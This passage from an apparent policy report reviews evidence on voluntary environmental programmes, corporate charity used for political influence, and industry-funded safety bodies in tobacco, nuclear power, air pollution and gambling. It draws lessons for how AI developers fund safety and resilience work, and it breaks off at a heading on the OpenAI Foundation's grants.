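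Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and tried to correct for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not. They found that companies had strong reasons to join, including public recognition and the chance to avoid the costs of liability and compulsory rules. With this correction, they concluded that the programme had significantly reduced releases.

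Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups and instead attributed the fall in releases between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme. According to Innes and Sam, the effect Khanna and Damon found disappears once the calculation allows for changes over time that affected all companies. If every factory's releases are falling by 8 per cent a year, a company's releases will be lower after it joins than before, even if the programme has no effect.

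Later studies left the question open. Innes and Sam also allowed for changes over time, used a broader sample of manufacturers, and found that the programme did reduce pollution. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found that participants cut their releases faster than non-participants. But the estimated effect was smaller when they recorded participation by company, a method that can count a plant as a participant because its owner signed up.

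On this evidence, 33/50 probably added modestly to an improvement already under way, and it may have added nothing. The comparison could understate the effect if companies that stayed out also cut pollution because they feared a law, but then the threat of a law would deserve more of the credit than the promises.

### Responsible Care before and after outside certification

In 1989, five years after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal in India, the main American trade association for chemical makers also launched its own programme, Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. Members promised to follow codes on preventing pollution and running plants safely, but the programme had no explicit penalties for those that did not.

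King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care's codes worked without sanctions. The study covered about 1,500 companies, according to Lenox's account in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said the whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, but Responsible Care members were improving more slowly than the industry overall.

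Selection could also explain this, if the companies that joined were those whose pollution was hardest to remove. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger dataset covering 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. To address selection, they looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study.

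One way to test the programme's effect is to study plants that became members because of conditions at their company's other plants. If a company joins because its Texas plant is in trouble, its Ohio plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own conditions. Comparing many such plants with similar non-members comes closer to a fair test. The result was no more favourable to the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) class both this study and King and Lenox's as evidence that self-regulation can be counter-productive.

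A programme can make things worse if membership protects a company whether or not it follows the programme's codes. If membership saves a company $3 million a year by reducing hostile attention, and following the codes costs $2 million, a member that follows them gains $1 million, while one that ignores them gains the full $3 million. Companies with the worst records attract the most hostile attention, so they have the strongest reason to join. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

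Responsible Care has required independent certification of every participant since 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end four years before that, and King and Lenox's study is older still, so their poor results describe a programme that relied on members' word. Those results are a reason to demand outside checks, but they do not show how well such checks work, and an auditor may certify that a company has the right procedures without measuring its emissions.

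In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King nevertheless writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care fulfil its promise.

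The wider record of voluntary environmental programmes is also discouraging. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies published between 1999 and 2007 and found that participants performed disappointingly. Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) reports Darnall's explanation that some companies take the credit without keeping to the goals, and that companies outside the programmes may set themselves stronger goals. In the magazine *Resources* (2007), a review of case studies found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvement and concluded that voluntary programmes are hard to defend where the public wants a major change in behaviour.

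### Lighter inspections for companies that volunteered

Innes and Sam were mainly interested in what companies got in return for joining 33/50. The EPA had said that the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that inspectors would treat companies the same whether or not they joined. To test this, Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. They counted inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act, because most of the 17 chemicals were air pollutants.

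They found that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of participants, and that companies joined partly because they expected this. Companies could save a substantial amount, since an enforcement action can lead to anything from a small penalty to costs of more than $100 million.

The companies sought the good opinion of officials more than that of shoppers. Innes and Sam found no sign that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers, and they note that even researchers had to work to get a list of participants. They did find evidence that companies wanted to deter boycotts and prevent stricter rules. Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a conservation group.

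Lighter inspection of volunteers can be sensible because inspectors have limited time, and a visit to a careless factory is likely to prevent more harm than a visit to a careful one. Innes and Sam describe an exchange in which companies got fewer inspections and regulators got less pollution. But the public gains from this exchange only if the pollution cuts are real and the programme caused them. If Vidovic and Khanna are right that releases would have fallen anyway, regulators reduced inspections without getting any additional cut in pollution.

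The terms of the exchange were also hidden. Officially, 33/50 involved no exchange, so legislators and campaigners could not judge whether it was a good one. A later EPA programme, Performance Track, made this possible by openly offering its members less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits.

### Charitable gifts that follow committee seats

Companies can also seek favour by giving money away. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) studied 324 charitable foundations attached to large American companies from 1998 to 2014. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year.

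Members of Congress get much of their power over an industry from committee seats, which change as members gain seniority and others leave. Bertrand and colleagues identified the issues each company lobbied on most and the House members whose committees handled them. They then checked whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in a member's district when that member gained a relevant seat. Because they compared the same company and district over time, a bank's long-standing preference for New York charities could not explain any increase.

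Corporate gifts to charity rose when a member of Congress gained a relevant committee seat. They fell when a long-serving member left Congress and recovered as the successor gained seniority. The companies' campaign contributions followed the same pattern. In another test, charities with a member of Congress on the board were more than four times as likely to get a corporate grant as charities of similar size, location and type.

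Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much corporate charity is political by comparing it with campaign contributions. When a House member's committees covered 10 per cent more of a company's issues, the company's campaign contributions to that member rose by about 6.37 per cent, and its foundation's gifts in the district rose by about 0.40 per cent. The estimate assumes that campaign money is entirely political, that politically motivated gifts respond to committee seats as strongly as campaign money does, and that other gifts do not respond at all. The political share of giving is then 0.40 divided by 6.37, or about 6.3 per cent.

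That share of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 comes to $1.13 billion. That amount is about two and a half times what their political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, gave to candidates that year, and about a third of all spending on federal lobbying.

The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 10.4 per cent, and a less strict version of the calculation gives 15.9 per cent. The estimate also assumes that committee seats affect both kinds of money equally. If a seat makes campaign money twice as responsive as political gifts, the share doubles to 12.6 per cent.

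The remaining 94 per cent is not necessarily selfless either. A company that gives to impress the whole public, or all of Congress, has no reason to favour the districts of particular committee members, so this method would not detect its motive. The method also misses gifts that companies make directly rather than through a foundation, because companies do not have to disclose who receives them.

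Gifts for education and human services were most closely linked to committee seats, while gifts for health and the environment showed no clear link. If AI companies' giving follows the same pattern, a grant for school computing lessons deserves more suspicion than one for disease surveillance, though a difference between types of charity in older data is weak evidence for this.

### Charities that comment on the same rules as their donors

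The same economists then looked for signs that gifts affect what officials hear. Before adopting a rule, a US federal agency usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. An agency may discount what a company says about its own regulation but take notice if a charity with no obvious stake agrees.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched these comments to corporate foundations' tax records for 2003 to 2016. Their data include 16,008 comments by 892 large companies and 52,488 comments by 11,002 non-profits that had received corporate grants at some point.

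A charity was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given the charity money that year or the year before. This again compares the same company and charity at different times. The baseline chance was below two in a thousand for any given company, charity and year, because most charities have nothing to say about most rules. Even so, about a tenth of the average company's comments had a matching comment from a charity it had recently funded. In the strictest version of the test, gifts made the year after a comment showed no such link, which counts against the idea that the link merely reflected a long-standing shared interest.

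Bertrand and colleagues also used software to compare the words in each pair of comments, and found that a recent gift raised their similarity by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much pairs normally vary. The change is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. A separate check found no sign that funded charities were using their donors' vocabulary to argue the opposite case.

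The agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment, by 16 per cent of a standard deviation, when a charity the company had recently funded had also commented. In these cases, agencies that normally name commenters also mentioned the company about a third more often. These results did not change after accounting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. The first is that companies may be buying support. A Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from an electricity company and filed comments with the state's utility regulator that repeated the company's lobbying material word for word. The regulator cited those comments when it cut its energy-saving targets by 90 per cent. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting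 the company. In Missouri, a coal company stopped funding another NAACP branch after the branch criticised coal in comments to the EPA.

The other explanation is that companies fund charities that already agree with them. Suppose 20 charities have views on a draft rule, ten on each side, but only three on each side can afford to write a comment. If a company's gifts let five more of its sympathisers comment, the agency hears from eight charities on one side and three on the other. No charity has changed its mind, but an official who doesn't know about the gifts will misjudge the balance of opinion. Industrial selection distorts a field of research in the same way, because companies fund researchers whose work already favours them.

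Neither study can show that the public ended up with worse rules. The text of a rule is too different from a comment to compare the two directly, so Bertrand and colleagues compared comments with the agency's published explanation of the rule. An explanation that repeated a company's argument in order to reject it would also score as similar. The results therefore show that the company got the agency's attention, but not that it got the rule it wanted, and where it did, its argument may have been right.

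The studies also do not show whether the charities' own work lost any value. A food bank that signs a letter for its donor can still feed as many people. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that a good charity may instead miss out on donations because it is in the wrong congressional district, but they did not measure how often that happens.

### How closely these cases resemble AI safety spending

Voluntary pollution cuts most closely resemble AI developers' promises about their own conduct, such as a promise to test models before release, because in both cases companies offer to reduce a harm they cause. The comparison supports scepticism about promises without penalties or outside checks. It also gives a reason to ask what each company was doing before it signed, since a developer can promise to continue tests it already runs.

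However, nobody could repeat the pollution studies for AI. Those studies depended on a compulsory register of releases and on thousands of companies, most of which had not joined the voluntary programmes. AI has no register of harm by developer, and only a handful of companies make the most capable models. If nearly all of them sign a commitment, researchers have no comparison group.

Developers' own safety reports are a poor substitute for a compulsory register. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used figures that companies had to report, because earlier research had found that companies' voluntary reports of their greenhouse gas cuts were biased and might be only greenwash.

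Grants for AI defences are closer to corporate charity, because most of the benefit comes from someone else's work. But corporate charity in general may be a poor guide to their political risk. Most recipients of corporate gifts have no expertise in the donor's business, whereas officials consult the kind of organisation that tests AI models or defends against their misuse when they consider AI rules. Bertrand and colleagues found that companies were more likely to fund charities with expertise in an agency's field when the companies were themselves commenting on rules. The link between gifts and comments also tended to be stronger in industries dominated by a few firms, as frontier AI is.

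Some evidence points the other way. Non-profits that focus on research or policy comment more than others, but gifts seemed less likely to prompt them to comment. This result is marginal at best. Such organisations may have more of a reputation to protect, or may already comment on everything they care about.

Financial records would also be less complete for AI. Bertrand and colleagues could trace only grants from corporate foundations, so their method would not capture a developer's direct grants, its staff's personal donations or free access to its models. AI companies also spend openly on politics, which makes it harder to tell whether a charity's support made any difference.

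Officials could address part of the problem by asking everyone who comments on an AI rule to declare any money, computing credits or model access they receive from AI developers. If companies only fund groups that already agree with them, the main harm is that officials don't know about the gifts, and disclosure would reduce that harm. Disclosure would help less when a charity stays silent for fear of losing its grant, because a charity that doesn't comment wouldn't have to declare anything.

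## Industry-funded safety bodies in tobacco, nuclear power, air pollution and gambling

Disclosure lets officials see who paid for a piece of work, but the payer can still decide who gets money next year. Some industries have therefore put a separate organisation between the companies and the work they pay for. The strictest form is arm's-length funding, in which the payer does not choose the projects, the people or what they publish. A statutory levy, a charge on an industry set by law, also stops companies from choosing how much to pay.

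Tobacco companies, nuclear power companies, vehicle makers and bookmakers have all funded safety bodies, with very different results. These bodies differed in who controlled the work, whether the companies lost money when people got hurt, whether a regulator backed the body, and whether the companies could stop paying.

### The tobacco industry's research council

In 1950 a leading medical journal confirmed the link between smoking and lung cancer. Four years later, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. By paying for research and amplifying the sceptics,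 they could make the link look unsettled and reassure smokers.

The research could be sound and still help the companies. A good study of how heredity affects cancer, for example, would have suggested that scientists were still looking for the cause. A grant holder could work honestly for years without seeing anything wrong, much as the heart-drug researchers did under industrial selection.

The committee hired its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, from the sugar industry, which had been funding research to support its position since 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that Hockett was well placed to pass on the sugar industry's methods, though his change of job does not prove that he did. The article also describes how the US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its search for a less hazardous cigarette. Officials assumed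 that the companies wanted a safer product and knew more about cigarettes than the institute did. The companies did have the expertise, but a programme to improve the cigarette was also based on the assumption that people would keep buying cigarettes.

The tobacco industry's motives are unusually well documented because lawsuits in the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages of internal documents (Mitchell and McCambridge). Some of the clearest evidence concerns the Center for Indoor Air Research, a sister body that funded work on second-hand smoke. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) uses about 500 documents to trace one of the center's projects.

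In 1991 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, approved a plan to oppose federal action on second-hand smoke. Its advisers recommended research to show that people breathed too little smoke in a typical workplace to face a significant risk. A chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds then proposed such a study to the Center. It was classed as a "directed" project, so it skipped review by the Center's scientific board. The Center's directors approved $1.2 million in 1993 and later added $440,000. R.J. Reynolds designed the study, collected the air samples and analysed them. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory presented the results to the US workplace safety regulator, which was considering a rule against smoking at work. Neither the presentations nor the published paper fully disclosed the company's role.

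In the study, 1,564 non-smokers wore one air pump at work and another for the rest of the day. It concluded that people breathed two to four times as much smoke at home as at work. But its "smoking workplaces" included offices that confined smoking to certain areas and offices where nobody had seen anyone smoke.

Suppose the air in offices with unrestricted smoking and in smokers' homes contains 10 units of smoke. If half of the offices labelled "smoking" have no smoke, the average for those offices falls to 5, and homes appear twice as smoky as work. Barnes and colleagues regrouped the study's data and found that smoke-free workplaces would halve total exposure for people who lived with smokers and almost eliminate it for most other people.

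The measurements were therefore good enough to support the rule that the industry had paid to defeat. The companies did the damage by controlling the study's design and categories, and outsiders could correct it only because they eventually got the data. The documents are much better evidence of what the companies intended than of how far the study influenced the regulator.

Tobacco companies similarly promoted voluntary codes on packaging and marketing to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document from a large British-based company, which shows that the industry knew these codes did not work. Companies also ran programmes to discourage young people from smoking, often with governments as partners, but these either had no effect or increased smoking among the young.

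According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a 1998 settlement dissolved the council, the Center and the Tobacco Institute. A 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from recreating them in form or function.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 the cigarette company Philip Morris International pledged $80 million a year for 12 years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation had its own board, described itself as independent and said it wanted to end smoking. Within weeks, the World Health Organization said it would not work with the foundation and urged governments not to either.

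The foundation was formally more independent of its funder than the tobacco council was. But it depended on money from one company, which sold both cigarettes and alternatives to them. Research that encouraged smokers to switch would suit that company even if nobody at the foundation took instructions from it. Switching might also be good for smokers, so this shared interest does not show that the research was wrong. But the foundation could pursue its stated mission sincerely and still neglect research that its funder would not welcome.

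*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023) gives examples of staff and grantees misrepresenting evidence. One grantee opposed a New Zealand ban on smoking in cars, telling legislators that studies had not proved that smoke in a car causes disease, despite decades of evidence on second-hand smoke. Another, according to the analysis, called concerns about e-cigarettes a crusade built on junk science, a phrase the industry had used against unwelcome research in the 1990s.

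Foundation staff also wrote that flavours were not a main driver of e-cigarette use among young people, citing a paper that ranked flavours as the third most common reason. This example is more debatable, because whether the third most common reason is a "main" one depends partly on wording. Selected examples also cannot show how much of the foundation's research was misleading. The car example is more serious, because a ban on smoking in cars has little to do with helping smokers switch products and much to do with tobacco companies' older dispute with public health advocates.

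When the World Health Organization refused, it denied the foundation a very valuable endorsement, but it also turned away a possible source of money for helping people quit smoking. Gladden's objection to Rockefeller's public gift involved the same trade-off.

### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. That December, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants.

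Most of INPO's directors are chief executives of the companies it inspects, and they approve its budget and the dues that fund it, so it is not an arm's-length body. INPO describes this arrangement in its part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has a budget of about $110 million and 22 members, including every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. About 305 of its roughly 375 staff are permanent. The rest are on loan, mostly from the industry, and companies were due to lend another 650 people for short visits in 2025.

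The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying data from the site and another two weeks there, watching crews respond to simulated emergencies and examining everything from maintenance to safety culture. INPO has since replaced some of these large inspections with smaller visits, and adjusts team size to the plant's performance.

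INPO gives each plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which a former nuclear executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

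INPO put a reputation-seeking motive to good use. The executives were competing for the respect of people who knew how to run a reactor and had read the inspectors' findings, so good advertising would not have helped them. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who want a good image favour whatever their audience can see, which in INPO's case included maintenance.

Power companies also have a financial reason to stay in INPO and earn high grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the companies own, covers damage to their plants and charges less for sites with high grades. A company that leaves INPO has to show the insurer that it can arrange equivalent oversight. No company had tried this by 2011, and the Deepwater Horizon commission thought the insurer would quickly discuss ending cover for one that left. In 2011 the insurer could look at the grades only in INPO's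 office, but members now authorise INPO to give it copies of the inspection reports.

The companies also share an interest in avoiding accidents, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. INPO's budget averages $5 million per member. If a serious accident anywhere would cost each member $1 billion (an invented figure) in lost business and new requirements, INPO would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of such an accident by half a percentage point. A tobacco company had no comparable reason to want its research council to succeed, because the people its product harmed were its customers.

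INPO still needed the government's help with its most famous case. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately to further inspections, meetings and letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, then ordered the plant to shut. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988. This gave INPO its reputation for real power, but more than three years had passed since the first reports, and only the NRC could close the plant.

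INPO alerts managers to problems that they must legally report, and if the company does not report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure that the NRC hears about it. INPO otherwise keeps its inspection reports and grades confidential so that staff will speak frankly. The public therefore cannot check whether INPO graded a plant too generously. The Deepwater Horizon commission noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, had at times accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and had asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

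The nuclear industry's safety figures have improved greatly. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported a large fall in automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. INPO reports that radiation doses and industrial accidents were near their lowest levels ever at the end of 2024, and that the median plant could produce more than 93 per cent of its possible output. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO says its aim of halving serious equipment and operating problems from their 2021 level is proving difficult.

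Nobody can say how much of the long improvement INPO caused, because every American plant belongs to it and researchers have no non-member plants for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, credits the power companies, a strong regulator and INPO. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurance as a way to control AI risks, calls the nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation but also stresses the check that federal regulators provide.

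The NRC is reducing that check. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, cut its baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies this by the industry's improved performance since 2000, along with new technology and instructions from Congress and the president. If plants are safer, inspectors can reasonably spend less time on them. But INPO's work contributed to that improvement, so its success has become a reason to reduce the oversight that may have helped it succeed. The NRC also relies on operating data that INPO collects, and now has fewer inspection hours in which to notice gaps in that data.

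The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* objects more sharply to a separate change, under which the regulator will now only observe security exercises that plant managers run themselves. It says the industry's trade association had lobbied for this change for years.

Electric companies also policed their own handling of coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations, after political opposition blocked rules on it. The companies that had opposed the rules relied on a voluntary action plan, and the EPA stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The Deepwater Horizon commission used this case to argue that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it.

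### A research institute with two paymasters

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies the health effects of air pollution. It typically gets about half of its money from the EPA and half from companies that make vehicles and engines. An independent board governs it. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results.

Its best-known project began with research by other scientists. In 1993 Harvard scientists reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After accounting for other risks such as smoking, they found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In a larger study, based on American Cancer Society data on more than 550,000 people, the difference was 17 per cent. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to support new limits on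 fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs.

Industry groups and members of Congress attacked the studies, and some demanded that the scientists publish the underlying data. The scientists had promised participants confidentiality, so Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to whichever team it selected.

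The institute's board appointed a panel of experts, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Scientists and interested groups, including industry, advised on which questions to examine, and a different panel reviewed the finished work. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) gives the results. Krewski's team first checked the records and repeated the original calculations. It found that death rates differed by 28 per cent between the Harvard cities, compared with 26 per cent originally, and by 18 per cent in the larger study, compared with 17 per cent originally.

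The team then tested whether other factors could explain the result. It added some that the original scientists had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, along with dozens of features of the cities, including income and the number of hospital beds. Most made little difference. The link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Harvard data, it also dropped substantially when the team allowed for the decline in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible, which was a useful correction to the original studies but did not show that dirty air was harmless.

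People often cite this case as proof that industry money can pay for findings that hurt the industry. That is mostly fair, although the funders were not the companies with the most to lose. The institute's industry money came from vehicle makers, while Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes the findings as costly to power plants that burn fossil fuels. Vehicle makers also had something at stake, because engines produce fine particles, but funding from power companies would have been a harder test of the institute's independence.

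More recent work comes closer to such a test. The annual report of the Health Effects Institute (2025) describes a study by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, partly funded by vehicle makers, whose results favour regulating their products. It found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while local measures against traffic congestion had done little. The institute says this supports a large body of evidence in favour of emission limits.

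Having two funders with opposing interests makes it harder for either to pressure the institute, but it also means the institute can lose half of its support for reasons unrelated to its work. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for the core air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry gave about $5.3 million in both years. Industry's contribution went from about 1.2 times the size of those grants to 2.4 times. Over the same period, the EPA more than doubled what it paid the institute for energy research, to $5.1 million, so the EPA's total support did not fall. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received that year. If the core programme keeps losing public money, the balance that made its findings credible will weaken, even if no vehicle maker does anything wrong.

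### Great Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, gambling companies in Great Britain decided how much to donate for researching, preventing and treating gambling harm. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that passed it on to treatment services and researchers. It received about £50 million in donations in the year to March 2024.

Even an honest charity is in a weak position when it relies on voluntary donations from gambling companies, because they can give less the next year. These companies also earn money from customers who lose more than they can afford, so harm does not reduce their income the way a reactor accident would reduce a power company's. Critics could object to GambleAware's dependence on the industry's goodwill without showing that it had obeyed the industry. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) describes the voluntary system as too closely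 aligned with the gambling sector's point of view.

The levy took effect on 6 April 2025, and every licensed operator must pay it. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than twice what GambleAware had been receiving. According to Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*, the Gambling Commission, the industry regulator, distributes the money as the government directs, and the operators have no say in how it is spent. Half is for treatment, 30 per cent for prevention and 20 per cent for research.

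Public bodies decide what to fund. NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme* explains that the health service took over commissioning treatment in England on 1 April 2026. A government health office handles prevention in England, and the national research funding agency handles most of the research, while Scotland and Wales make their own arrangements. A company therefore cannot reward a friendly researcher, drop a critical charity, or reduce its payment because it dislikes the results.

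But complaints about independence have continued. The LabourList article says that the first round of prevention grants excluded some independent charities with a public health approach, and that people fear the old system will continue under another name. SBC News (2026), a gambling industry publication, lists the recipients, which shared about £25.4 million. They include GamCare, the largest treatment charity from the voluntary era, and many other national and local organisations.

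Officials had a reason to fund established charities, which had trained staff and existing patients. But those charities had grown on industry money, so changing the funder did not immediately change who was qualified to apply. The same problem arose in Holman and Bruner's simulation when a public funder rewarded past productivity. The excluded charities may also have submitted weaker bids, and we can't tell from one side's complaint which explanation is right.

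The change was also disruptive. Companies received their first invoices in September 2025, but the health service did not take charge of treatment until April 2026. Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the government hurriedly set up a short-term fund for charities that the industry had previously paid. GambleAware closed, and SBC News (2026) found several other charities worried about whether their work could survive under the new system, in which treatment money comes from NHS England, which the government is dismantling. GamCare kept a £16 million reserve to protect its front-line services during the change, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026).

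A levy removes the risk that a company will withdraw its money, but it leaves charities exposed to government delays and reorganisations. A helpline has to pay its staff every month, so a late public grant can do as much damage as the cancellation of a private one.

The levy has produced more money and new institutions, but there is no good evidence yet on whether it reduces harm. The University of Glasgow's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* describes one of the new bodies, an evidence centre that Glasgow runs with three other universities. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026), a minister promised an annual report on how the government spends the levy, with the first due in summer 2026. A spending report will not show whether gambling is harming fewer people. That would take several years of data on gambling harm, and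 researchers would still have to separate the levy's effect from that of other changes in gambling rules.

### Comparing the five arrangements

| Body | Who controlled the work | Did harm cost the payers money? | Regulator behind it | Could payers stop? | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research council and its sister body | The companies | Not until the lawsuits | None | Yes | Research used to sustain doubt |
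| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Its own board, with one company's money | Very little | None | Largely | Research and advocacy, some of it misleading |
| INPO | The companies' chief executives | Yes, for all of them | Strong | Only by risking their insurance | Inspections and confidential grades |
| Health Effects Institute | Independent board and committees | Partly, through stricter limits | The regulator pays about half | Yes | Published research, some of it unwelcome to industry |
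| British gambling levy | Public bodies | No | The law sets the charge | No | More than double the money, effect on harm unknown |

Four of these cases are well known, and people tend to remember safety bodies that went very badly or very well, which can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose 40 industries set up safety bodies, 20 with a strong regulator behind them and 20 without, and that in each group three do very well and three very badly. The regulator has made no difference, but someone who happened to study two successes from the first group and two failures from the second would conclude that a strong regulator was decisive.

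Two less famous organisations, one American and one European, funded research with alcohol companies' money. They closed in 2014 and 2020, for reasons that Mitchell and McCambridge describe as unclear. Both advertised their grants openly and used outside reviewers. Some researchers on their scientific committees recalled rare attempts to interfere with decisions, which they said they had refused. Neither organisation caused a known scandal or settled a major dispute. But they drew young researchers into lasting ties with the industry, which suggests that open competition and peer review are not sufficient safeguards when the industry is the only funder.

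Comparisons within a single industry depend less on which famous cases are chosen. Electric companies policed themselves over both reactors and coal ash, and their record is far better on reactors, where there was an active regulator. The risks also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the regulator's effect. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the industry's inspectors dealt with the same managers throughout, and the managers gave way after the regulator closed the plant.

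The cases give mixed support to the idea that a safety body must be at arm's length from its funders. Nuclear plant operators completely control INPO, yet it has some of the strongest results. The most likely explanation is that an accident at one plant hurts every operator, so they all want inspectors who find problems. Cigarette makers and bookmakers profit from the behaviour that causes the harm, so they have reason to want a body that finds as little as possible. Arm's-length funding therefore matters most where companies profit from harmful behaviour.

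How much reason AI companies have to investigate a danger depends on the danger. If one developer's model helped someone cause a disaster, all the leading developers would probably face public anger and new rules, so they have a reason to inspect one another seriously. They have much less reason to look hard for evidence that people are becoming dependent on chatbots, because dependent users are loyal customers. Research on that question would be better done by a body like the Health Effects Institute, or funded through a levy.

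Keeping safety work separate from lobbying also seems to help. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, either publicly or with legislators, because doing so could damage its credibility. The Deepwater Horizon commission insisted that any similar body for oil should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had a long record of opposing stricter safety rules. In the tobacco industry, by contrast, the lobbying organisation helped decide what research the companies needed.

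The two most successful bodies differ in how much of the evidence outsiders can see. The Health Effects Institute publishes its results and had an independent team examine the original records. INPO keeps its findings private, which is acceptable because a regulator does its own inspections and can close a plant. An industry that copied INPO's confidentiality without such a regulator would be asking the public to take its word, as the chemical companies in Responsible Care did before they brought in outside certification.

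## What AI developers' safety and resilience money has paid for

AI developers and the foundations that hold their shares choose how much to give and who receives it, much as British bookmakers did before the gambling levy. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, has promised the most.

### From a $25 billion pledge to the first grants

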